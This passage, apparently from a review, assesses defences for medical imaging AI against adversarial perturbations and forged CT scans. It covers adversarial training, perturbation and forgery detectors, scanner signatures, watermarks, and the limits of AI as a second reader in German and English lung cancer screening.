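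Before this training, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation changed the model's rating on 52% of the images. Afterwards, the attack succeeded on 7%, or 13% when the team also trained the model against attacks on the location. Performance on clean images didn't measurably change.

The 7% may be too optimistic. The search attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so it should have succeeded at least as often as FGSM, which reached about 75% on the undefended model. The search attack reached only 52%, so it probably missed some perturbations that would have worked. FGSM also succeeded about 60% of the time on the hardened model at ε = 0.1, although a change that large might be visible. The test object, a cylinder in a plastic block, is also much simpler than a nodule among blood vessels.

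### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images. Their method changes batch normalisation, a step between a network's layers that keeps the signals in a similar range:

output = γ × (input − average) / spread + β

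During training, the network calculates the average and spread from the current batch of images and learns γ and β. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so a single set of values is a compromise. Han and colleagues gave the network two sets, one for clean images and one for attacked images, with all other parameters shared.

The networks were trained on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, with ε = 0.005 and ten attack steps, and separately on 6,691 small CT images of lung tumours. With one set of normalisation values, adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the CT images and had less effect on the much larger X-ray collection. With two sets, the AUC didn't differ significantly from that of an ordinary network. The X-ray result largely held on 22,433 images from another institution, although the adversarially trained network did slightly worse on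 some findings, such as an enlarged heart.

However, the accuracy on clean images seems to come from the first set of values and the resistance to attacks from the second, according to Han and colleagues. A hospital that used the first set for every scan might lose much of the protection, while using the second would probably lose some accuracy. Because the hospital doesn't know which images have been attacked, switching between the sets would require software that recognises them, and an attacker could then try to fool that software.

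Adversarial training also improved maps of the pixels that most influenced each network. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On the CT images, the average score was 0.47 for the ordinary network and 2.50 for the adversarially trained network with two sets of values. A clearer map might help a radiologist notice that a model is relying on the wrong part of an image, but the study didn't test whether it improves diagnoses.

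### Attacks and ordinary changes at once

A model also has to work on images from different scanners. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combines adversarial training with changes in contrast. The training loss penalises the model for misclassifying perturbed images and for giving different outputs for the clean, perturbed and contrast-adjusted versions of the same image.

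On chest X-rays of COVID-19, pneumonia and healthy lungs, this method kept its accuracy on clean images and lost accuracy slowly as the attack grew stronger. Plain adversarial training was 3 to 5 percentage points more accurate under the strongest attacks but was much more sensitive to a change in contrast. On ultrasound images, both methods lost some accuracy on clean images.

Mouton and colleagues found that, on four of their five datasets, networks given plain adversarial training did better than ordinary networks on images with common changes such as blur, noise and different contrast. But they averaged their results over many kinds of change, which could hide a weakness to one of them. A hospital would therefore have to test such a network on images from its own scanners.

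The table sets the results for clean and attacked images side by side. Each arrow runs from ordinary to robust training.

| Study | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| *No Surprises*, nodules on CT, attack noise added | Average sensitivity 83.6% → 85.6% | Confidence in a real nodule 0.25 → 0.91, attack computed on the old network |
| Han and colleagues, chest X-rays, two sets of values | No significant difference in AUC | Much smaller loss of performance |
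| Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, chest X-rays | No loss of accuracy | Slower loss of accuracy as attacks grow stronger |
| Mouton and colleagues, five collections of small images | Accuracy 2 to 12 points lower | Accuracy at most 0.04% → 57–74% |
| Balli and colleagues, plastic block on CT | No measurable change | Attack succeeds on 52% → 7% of images |

### Catching perturbed images before the model reads them

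Another option is to leave the classifier unchanged and train separate software to reject perturbed images. The Yale group that had attacked a lung CT classifier with PGD later tested this approach in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023). They trained five detectors on clean images and on images they had perturbed with the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps much as PGD does.

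Two of the detectors were deep networks, and the other three applied simpler statistical methods to features that a deep network had extracted. The table gives each detector's accuracy under BIM, first with ε = 0.004 and then with ε = 0.008. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

| Detector | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 99.2% → 99.3% | 100% → 100% | 85.8% → 88.4% |
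| DenseNet | 98.4% → 99.1% | 98.7% → 100% | 75.8% → 91.7% |
| Logistic regression | 87.6% → 92.3% | 69.8% → 83.0% | 87.0% → 95.3% |
| Support vector machine | 86.9% → 91.4% | 68.7% → 80.6% | 81.3% → 84.1% |
| Random forest | 81.2% → 89.1% | 61.7% → 75.9% | 70.9% → 97.9% |

Joel and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which software was far better than human experts at detecting perturbations in chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

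Even a very accurate detector could raise many false alarms, though, because attacks are likely to be rare. The ResNet detector scored 100% on the mix of clean and PGD-perturbed CT images, so it rejected none of the roughly 870 clean ones. With a sample that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 290. A hospital that checked 10,000 images a year might then reject about 35 genuine ones, even if it faced no attacks.

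Larger perturbations were easier to detect but did more harm to the classifier's performance. A larger perturbation makes the image less like a normal one, which helps the detector, but it also pushes the image further past the point where the classifier changes its answer. Joel and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because perturbations small enough to go undetected usually do less harm.

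That holds for the average image, but an attacker can choose which image to alter. In the linear example, a benign nodule with a score of −0.3 needs an ε of about 0.0073 to cross zero, while a borderline one with a score of −0.05 needs only about 0.0012. The second attack would be much harder to detect. Borderline nodules are also the ones on which a radiologist is most likely to want the model's opinion. Training the detectors on smaller perturbations made them more sensitive, but if the perturbations were too small, the detectors couldn't learn to distinguish altered images from unaltered ones.

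Joel and colleagues also compared detection with adversarial training on a mix of clean and attacked CT images. Detection raised accuracy from 50.6% to 75.6%, adversarial training to 75.8%, and the two together to 77.6%. The first two results are not directly comparable, because the adversarially trained model gave a diagnosis for every image, whereas the detector removed the attacked ones, which somebody would still have to read.

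The combined results also show roughly how adversarial training affected accuracy on clean images. The detector removed practically all the attacked images, so the combined accuracy is close to the retrained model's accuracy on clean ones. By this estimate, retraining lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 70.4% for mammograms but raised it slightly for lung CT, from 75% to about 78%.

### Looking for an added or removed nodule

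A forgery detector looks for traces left by an image generator. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, tested eight such detectors, of which three used conventional statistical methods and five were deep networks. The altered slices came from the CT-GAN scans, 41 with an added cancer and 65 with a cancer removed, and the genuine slices came from LIDC-IDRI.

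| Images | Accuracy, conventional methods | Accuracy, deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full slices | 95% | 43–61% |
| Crops around the known spot | 98–100% | 63–71% |
| The same crops, plus rotated, flipped and shifted copies | 93–98% | 95–99% |
| Slices trimmed to the lungs | 92–100% | 31–59% |
| The same slices, plus copies | 91–99% | 93–98% |

Solaiyappan and Wen conclude that software can detect these forgeries with near-perfect accuracy, and they contrast this with the radiologists' accuracy in the open CT-GAN trial. But the radiologists had to search whole scans, while the detectors in the most successful test received a crop centred on the altered spot. Cropping works for an added nodule because a radiologist can point to it, but nobody knows where to crop when a nodule has been removed.

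The tests were also very small. The published rates for the conventional methods on the trimmed slices are consistent with a test set of only 25 images. A detector that gets all 25 right could have a true accuracy as low as about 86%. The deep networks did well only after the team added copies of the images, and the test set apparently contained copies too. If the team made the copies before splitting the images into training and test sets, the networks had already trained on the same nodules at a different angle.

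The detectors may even have learned to recognise the source of a file instead of a forgery, since all the altered slices came from one collection and all the genuine ones from another. Heat maps showed that the deep networks relied partly on the black border and the tissue outside the lungs, where CT-GAN changes nothing. In a three-class test, the networks usually recognised genuine slices but often confused added cancers with removed ones, and the best overall accuracy was 80%. Recognising the collection could explain this pattern, though CT-GAN might also leave the same trace whether it adds or removes a nodule. Running the detectors on the untouched scans in the CT-GAN release would help to show whether they recognise the collection or the forgery.

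To find a removal, the software would have to check every slice, which raises the chance of a false alarm in each scan. One of the best networks correctly cleared 99.3% of genuine slices in the test on trimmed slices with copies. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one slice in about half of genuine 100-slice scans.

This comparison used only CT-GAN forgeries, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would work on forgeries from an unfamiliar generator. The M3DSYNTH collection of altered lung scans allows a better test because it includes forgeries from both GANs and a diffusion model. In the M3DSYNTH experiments, detectors trained on the collection worked well even when the training and test forgeries didn't match. This is encouraging, but a newer generator may leave different traces. The diffusion method of Kannan and colleagues, for example, restores the original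 lung around the nodule after every step, so a detector that depends on changes elsewhere in the image would find nothing. The purpose-built detector that outperformed human experts in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* would also need to be tested on forgeries from unfamiliar generators.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Neither Joel and colleagues nor Solaiyappan and Wen tested an attacker who knew a detector was in use. Such an attacker could look for a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer without triggering the detector. Since the best detectors are also neural networks, the method that misleads the classifier can in principle mislead them too.

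The same problem affects forgery detectors. A GAN's discriminator is a kind of forgery detector, so someone with a copy of a hospital's detector could use it as a second discriminator and train the generator until both classified its images as real.

A detector can still make an attack harder, because the attacker has to fool two models within the same limit on visible change and may have to accept a weaker effect. Keeping the detector secret would also help, though an attacker could train a substitute. A fair test would give the attacker full knowledge of the detector and report how often an altered image fools both the detector and the model it protects. Until researchers run that test, accuracy figures near 100% apply only to attackers who ignore the detector.

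### Signing the scan

A digital signature doesn't depend on how an altered image looks. First, the scanner's software runs the whole file through a hash function, which turns it into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single voxel by one Hounsfield unit changes about half of those bits. The scanner then uses a private key, a secret number stored in the machine, to make the signature:

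signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

The radiologist's workstation recalculates the hash from the file it receives and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. The public key can verify a signature but can't make one. If someone removed a 12 mm nodule while the scan was on its way to the archive, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The check also fails for a perturbation that no person could see, whichever generator or attack produced the change.

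The signature can reveal only changes made after signing. An intruder who controls the scanner's workstation can alter the image first, and the scanner will then sign the forgery as genuine. An intruder who steals the private key can sign forgeries herself. The signature also has to cover the patient's name and the date, or an attacker could attach a different patient's genuine scan to the record. A failed check shows that the file has changed but not where, so the hospital still needs a protected copy of the original or a new scan.

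If the archive compresses a scan or the AI software rescales it during routine processing, the new version no longer matches the signature. The AI software therefore has to check the original file before processing it, and any system that saves a new version has to sign it. The workstation also has to reject unsigned files, because otherwise an attacker could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

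The DICOM standard defines how to attach a signature to an image. It is unclear how many hospitals used signatures in 2025 and 2026, because recent counts of exposed imaging servers covered encryption and access controls instead. Nearly all the servers that Yaben and colleagues examined lacked even those protections, so they are unlikely to check signatures. The FDA's advice on checking incoming data doesn't require signatures.

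### What encryption and watermarks add

Encryption scrambles a scan while it travels between two machines, so that someone listening on the network can't read it. Modern encrypted connections also reveal changes made on the way. Mirsky and colleagues intercepted readable scans, which a properly configured encrypted connection would have prevented. But the protection ends when the scan arrives. An intruder inside the archive, or a staff member with a valid password, can alter the stored file, and the archive will then send the forgery over a secure connection. Signatures and encryption therefore work best together.

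A watermark is part of the pixels, so unlike a separate signature, it stays in the image if someone saves the pixels in another format. Solaiyappan and Wen note that a hospital needs special hardware or software to add the watermark before sending the image.

A fragile watermark breaks when the pixels change and can show which part of the image someone altered. A robust watermark survives ordinary processing and helps to prove where the image came from. Solaiyappan and Wen cite two watermarking methods that researchers tested against random noise and filtering. However, a mark that survives such changes might also survive the removal of a small nodule, which alters only a tiny part of the scan.

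Watermarks also change the image they protect. The ones Apostolidis and Papakostas tested made classifiers less accurate, so a hospital would have to test its AI software on watermarked scans before adopting watermarks. A signature avoids this problem because it is stored separately from the pixels.

The table compares how the defences deal with the two kinds of alteration.

| Defence | Imperceptible perturbation | Content tampering |
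|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Makes attacks harder, sometimes at a cost in accuracy on clean images | Doesn't help, because the model reads the false evidence correctly |
| Detector of perturbed images | Catches most known attacks above a certain size, untested against attackers who adapt to it | Not designed for this |
| Forgery detector | Not designed for this | Promising results in small tests, uncertain with new generators and attackers who adapt to it |
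| Signature made at the scanner | Reveals any change after signing, but none before | Reveals any change after signing, but none before |
| Encrypted connection | Prevents undetected changes in transit, but not in the archive or at the scanner | Prevents undetected changes in transit, but not in the archive or at the scanner |
| Fragile watermark | Can reveal changes after marking, but may itself disturb the model | Can reveal and locate changes after marking |
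| Robust watermark | May survive the change and miss it | Helps to prove origin but may miss a small local change |

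## What an AI second reader adds when the image is altered

A hospital that can't verify its image files might hope that a second reader will notice altered images. In lung cancer screening, that reader is now often software. How much the software helps depends on when the radiologist sees its output and whether both misread the same scans.

### Four ways to combine a radiologist and a model

With a second reader in the strict sense, the radiologist reads the scan alone before seeing the software's marks, whereas with a concurrent reader the marks are on the screen from the start. Software can also sort the scans before anyone reads them, so that radiologists spend less time on those it classes as normal, or never open them. Finally, it can read the scans without a radiologist.

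Germany's lung cancer screening programme, which began on 1 April 2026 for heavy smokers aged 50 to 75, legally requires a radiologist to read each scan first without detection software and then with it. The requirement is in the *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), the ordinance that permits the scans. If the radiologist finds nothing that needs attention before the next yearly scan, the reading ends there. Otherwise, a second radiologist at a specialised lung cancer centre reads the scan in the same order, and the two agree on a joint assessment.

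According to the government's reasoning in the Bundesanzeiger, a doctor who reads the scan alone first isn't influenced by the software, and the two can then make up for each other's mistakes. The government considers this combination good enough that a clear scan needs no second radiologist, which saves scarce staff.

A scan with a fabricated nodule therefore goes to two radiologists, but a scan with a tumour removed goes to only one. The second radiologist works from the scan that the first one sends, according to *Lungenkrebs-Früherkennung mit Niedrigdosis-Computertomographie bei starken Raucherinnen und Rauchern* (2026), a guide from the national association of insurance doctors (KBV). If someone altered the file at the first practice, both radiologists read the altered version.

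According to *European guidance on low dose CT for lung cancer screening*, researchers still have to establish whether AI works better as a second or a concurrent reader. NICE, which advises the health service in England, considers AI software used alongside a clinician's review potentially cost-effective in lung screening, but asks centres that use it to collect more evidence. Its committee wanted research on how such software affects the accuracy of finding and measuring nodules.

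Software that sorts lung screening scans or replaces a reader is mostly limited to research. *Potential for AI as First Reader in Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) compared the Lung-RADS categories that software and radiologists each assigned to 4,104 scans from a screening trial. In Germany, IQWiG's preliminary assessment, *AI-unterstützte Diagnose bei Lungenkrebs*, covers AI without a radiologist only as a supplementary question.

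*Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested software in place of the first of two human readers in Japan. Three models found 62.5% to 77.3% of the abnormalities, compared with 59.3% for the first readers. The team took the abnormal X-rays from those that the original double reading had flagged, so the test left out cancers that both people had missed. Those are the cases where a different kind of reader could add most.

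The table shows what each arrangement would mean for a patient if a perturbation made the model miss a visible tumour.

| Arrangement | Lung CT screening in 2025–2026 | Effect of the model's false all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| AI after the radiologist | Required in Germany | She has already had a chance to find the tumour |
| AI alongside the radiologist | European guidance leaves open whether this is the better order | She sees the wrong result while she is still searching |
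| AI sorts the scans first | Research | She may search less carefully or never open the scan |
| AI alone | Research | Nobody looks for the tumour |

### Why the two readers have to make different mistakes

Suppose a radiologist misses a share p of cancers, a model misses the same share, and a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss p × p. Usually they are related, because a faint nodule is hard for a person and for software. The correlation ρ measures how closely the errors go together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. Each reader's errors have a variance of p(1 − p), so the correlation adds ρ times that amount:

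share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Subtracting this from p gives the share the model could recover, (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). The table gives the results for p = 0.1.

| Correlation ρ | Missed by both | Missed by the radiologist but found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but the number of extra cancers it could help the radiologist catch falls from nine in 100 to none. The real gain would be smaller, because she also has to accept the model's correct marks, which readers in the Seoul X-ray experiment didn't always do.

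An altered file can cause a shared failure even if the two readers' ordinary errors are unrelated. Suppose each reader independently misses 10% of cancers on genuine scans, but someone has removed the tumour from 10% of the cancer patients' scans, and both readers miss all of those. Each reader then misses 19% of cancers overall, and they both miss the same 10.9%. The formula now gives ρ = 0.47, although neither reader has changed.

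If someone had altered only one scan in a million, the correlation ρ would stay practically at zero. A hospital could therefore measure a low correlation on thousands of past cases and still know nothing about how its two readers would perform on an altered scan.

### When the tumour is gone from the file

For readers with different miss rates, p and q, the formula becomes:

share missed by both = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

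By CT-GAN's headline rates, radiologists miss 94% of removed cancers and the model misses all of them. Adding the model as a second reader therefore leaves the miss rate at 94%, however correlated the two readers' errors are. By the paper's lower figures, the model would recover at most four removals in 30.

A second radiologist would hardly do better. If she also missed 94%, and her errors were unrelated to her colleague's, the two together would still miss 88%. Mirsky and colleagues measured agreement among their three radiologists and the model at 0.84 out of 1, and concluded that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results. Since 70 of the 100 scans in the two trials were altered, much of this agreement was probably on a wrong diagnosis.

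A negative result from the model can also give false reassurance when the scan has been altered. On a genuine scan, a negative result is evidence against cancer. Forte and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 68%. At those rates, the result is negative for 7% of people with cancer and 68% of people without it, so a negative result divides the odds of cancer by about ten. This would lower a patient's risk from 1% to about 0.1%.

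After a successful removal, a negative AI result carries no information, so the estimated risk should not change. But the radiologist can't tell an altered image from an unaltered one, so she will reasonably apply the tenfold reduction to both.

### When the tumour is visible but the model reports none

The closest evidence on perturbations aimed at the model comes from an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, in which the share of cancers missed rose from 2.7% to 33.0% when a sham AI wrongly reported "normal". Among 1,000 patients with similar cancers, that would mean 330 missed cancers instead of 27, although the experiment was too small for a precise estimate.

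An older mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein's team cites, found a similar result. For cancers that the detection software had missed, 21% of readers who used the software reported a cancer, compared with 46% of readers who worked without it. The two groups were made up of different people, so differences between the readers could explain part of the gap.

In both experiments, readers did worse with a wrong second opinion than with none. The formula for shared misses can't produce this result because it assumes that the radiologist's miss rate stays the same whatever the model's output, so a second reader at worst has no effect.

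Having the radiologist read the image and record an opinion before seeing the AI result should limit the harm. This is an inference, because Bernstein's radiologists saw the AI result together with the image, never just after reading it alone. A false all-clear could make a radiologist search less carefully or give up a finding she has already made. Reading alone first prevents only the first of these. If reading first prevented half of the 303 extra misses in the example, the miss rate would be about 18%. If she never gave up a recorded finding, the miss rate would stay at 2.7%.

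The German rules only partly secure this protection. The ordinance requires the software to store its analysis with the images, but it doesn't require the radiologist to record her unaided opinion separately. If she changes her mind, the file may contain only the software's answer and her final report. A dated note of her first reading would make it easier for her to stand by that reading, and would let investigators see later whether the software had changed the diagnosis.

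Reading first also does less to protect measurements. German screening software must calculate each nodule's volume and doubling time, and Snoeckx and colleagues recommend growth measured by such software as the main test for solid nodules. A radiologist can find a nodule by eye, but she has no equally precise volume of her own to compare with the software's. Paul, Joel and their colleagues attacked the classification of nodules, so their results don't show whether a perturbation could distort a volume measurement.

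A perturbation that hides tumours from the model deprives the radiologist of its help, even if the radiologist is never swayed by its output. If each reader misses 10% of cancers (p = 0.1) and their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the radiologist and model together miss 5.5% of cancers on genuine scans. If a perturbation hides every tumour from the model, they miss 10%, the same as the radiologist alone. A second radiologist with the same error rate and correlation would be unaffected by the perturbation, so two radiologists would still miss 5.5%. Germany's decision to do without a second radiologist for clear scans therefore means more missed cancers under this kind of attack, but makes hardly any difference when the tumour has been removed from the file.

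### Would disagreement expose an attack?

Even when the software is wrong, its disagreement with the radiologist could be a useful warning, as when a perturbation hides an obvious tumour from the model. But readers also disagree about genuine scans, so disagreement alone doesn't show that an image was altered. The European Lung Foundation's *How artificial intelligence (AI) could support lung cancer screening* (2026) points out that different radiologists may assess the same nodule differently.

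Suppose the radiologist and the model disagree on 10% of ordinary scans, and someone has altered one scan in a million. In the best case for detection, every altered scan causes a disagreement:

chance that a disputed scan is altered ≈ (0.000001 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.00001

At most about one disagreement in 100,000 would then involve an altered scan. Both inputs are assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If someone had altered one scan in 1,000, the figure would still be only about one disagreement in 100.

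Radiologists in England's screening programme have read more than a million low-dose scans since 2020, according to EMJ's *NHS Lung Cancer Screening Scales Imaging Nationwide*. On the assumptions above, that would mean one altered scan and about 100,000 disagreements. Mirsky's radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan. At that pace, checking every disputed scan would take nearly 17,000 hours, and the radiologist would still have to recognise the forgery.

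Removed tumours fall far short of the best case. At CT-GAN's headline rates, the radiologists and the model disagree on only 6% of removals, less often than the 10% assumed for ordinary scans. A disagreement would therefore lower the probability of this kind of tampering from one in a million to about one in 1.7 million. With the paper's lower figures, they could disagree on up to 23% of removals, but a disagreement would still raise the probability to only about one in 430,000.

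Counting disagreements between radiologists and the AI across many scans is a more promising way to detect tampering than examining a single disagreement. If they disagree on about 10% of scans, a hospital that reads 1,000 scans a week would expect about 100 disagreements, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 80 and 120. A sudden rise to 150 would deserve an investigation. The cause could be a perturbation applied to many patients' scans, but it could also be a software update or a new scanner. A single altered scan would not noticeably change the count.

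Experience in breast screening suggests that hospitals would struggle to investigate every disagreement between the AI and the human reader as possible tampering. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing one of two human readers with AI would have raised the number of arbitration readings, in which a further reader settles the case, from 7,740 to 12,408. In the studies collected in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, the change in arbitration ranged from a fall of 29% to a rise of 305%. In one of them, changing the model's cut-off reduced the rise from 305% to 113%. The rate of disagreement therefore depends partly on the cut-off that the hospital or software maker chooses.

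Disagreements between radiologists and AI can take years to resolve even when the image is unaltered. In a German breast screening study, radiologists rejected some of the alerts from a software "safety net". It will take two to three years of follow-up to show whether they were right, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

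### Evidence from outside the file

An independent check has to use something the attacker didn't alter, and the easiest option is an earlier scan. The German ordinance requires the practice to have the images and reports from the patient's last two screening scans before it makes a new one, or from the last scan if there has been only one. The practice may go ahead without them if getting them is impossible or would take unreasonable effort, for instance because the previous practice has closed.

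Whether an earlier scan reveals that a tumour has been erased from a later one depends on how fast the tumour grew. A 12 mm tumour that doubles in volume every 260 days would have measured nearly 9 mm a year before, large enough for an early follow-up scan under the European rule. With a doubling time of 100 days, it would have measured about 5 mm, and the patient would have returned after a year. A radiologist who sees that a 5 mm spot has vanished may well conclude that it was inflammation that has healed.

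Earlier images may also be stored in the same archive as the new one, where an intruder could alter both. Altering every copy of a written report is harder. Under the KBV guide, radiologists should send patients a structured report within 14 days, so a patient may have a copy at home that an intruder in the archive can't reach.

A genuine repeat scan would reveal an added or removed nodule, but it exposes the patient to about 1.5 millisieverts more radiation. In Germany, the doctor's fee for an early follow-up scan is 586 points. *Übersicht EBM-Leistungen Früherkennung Lungenkrebs*, a fee list from the Bavarian doctors' association (KVB), lists 87 points at €11.08, so the fee is about €75. A second radiologist's reading is 389 points, or about €50, but that radiologist would be reading the same altered file.

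Repeating a million screening scans to find one altered scan would cost about €75 million in fees alone and expose a million people to extra radiation. German screening rules also allow a new scan within 12 months only if the last one showed something that needs checking, which it would not if the alteration had successfully removed the signs of cancer. A doctor could still order a diagnostic scan outside the programme, but only with a concrete reason to suspect cancer, such as symptoms.

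Positron emission tomography (PET) shows how strongly tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. A fabricated nodule takes up none, but a small or slow-growing tumour may also take up little. A PET scan is also a digital file, so it is an independent check only if the attacker can't access it. A biopsy provides tissue, but it can burden patients physically and psychologically, according to the Bundesanzeiger.

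A benign result wouldn't necessarily make anyone suspect tampering. Forte and colleagues cite earlier studies that found benign disease in up to 40% of operations done to diagnose a nodule.

How soon a fabricated nodule is discovered depends on what the radiologist orders. The radiologists in Mirsky's study judged that about a third of the fabricated cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up. Revel, Biederer and colleagues recommend watchful waiting for most subsolid nodules, which look wholly or partly hazy, to avoid unnecessary treatment. A patient with a fabricated hazy nodule might therefore avoid a biopsy but live with the false finding for longer.

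### An aid to detection or an independent safeguard?

The main reason to use AI is to find cancers in patients whose scans have not been altered. The English programme diagnosed 7,193 lung cancers in its first five years, according to EMJ. Suppose 8,000 people in a programme of that size have lung cancer, radiologists miss 10% of them, and the correlation between the radiologists' errors and the model's is 0.5. The model could then find up to 360 of the cancers that radiologists missed. If someone altered one scan in a million, tampering would affect about one person. A hospital that switched off useful software for fear of altered images would probably harm far more patients than it protected.

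The best measurements of this benefit come from breast screening. In the estimate that predicted more arbitration, AI as a second reader would have raised detection from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women and cut total reading time by 32.1%. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, AI as an additional reader found more cancers but also led to 6% more work and 11.3% more recalls. There is less evidence for lung CT, because the Seoul trial recorded no cancers in either group.

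The software is not an independent safeguard against altered images. If a hospital's radiologists and its model each miss 10% of cancers, the chance that both miss the same cancer is 1% only if their errors are unrelated, and on an altered file their errors are related. The software in the Seoul CT trial was integrated into the image archive, according to ReachMD, so a forgery stored there would probably have reached both the software and the radiologists.

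A hospital could make the two readers more independent by sending the model its own copy of the scan straight from the scanner. If someone then removed a tumour from the archived copy, the model might mark a nodule where the radiologist saw only clear lung. She would probably dismiss the mark as another false positive. But a hospital with both copies could compare them voxel by voxel and find the change without a model.
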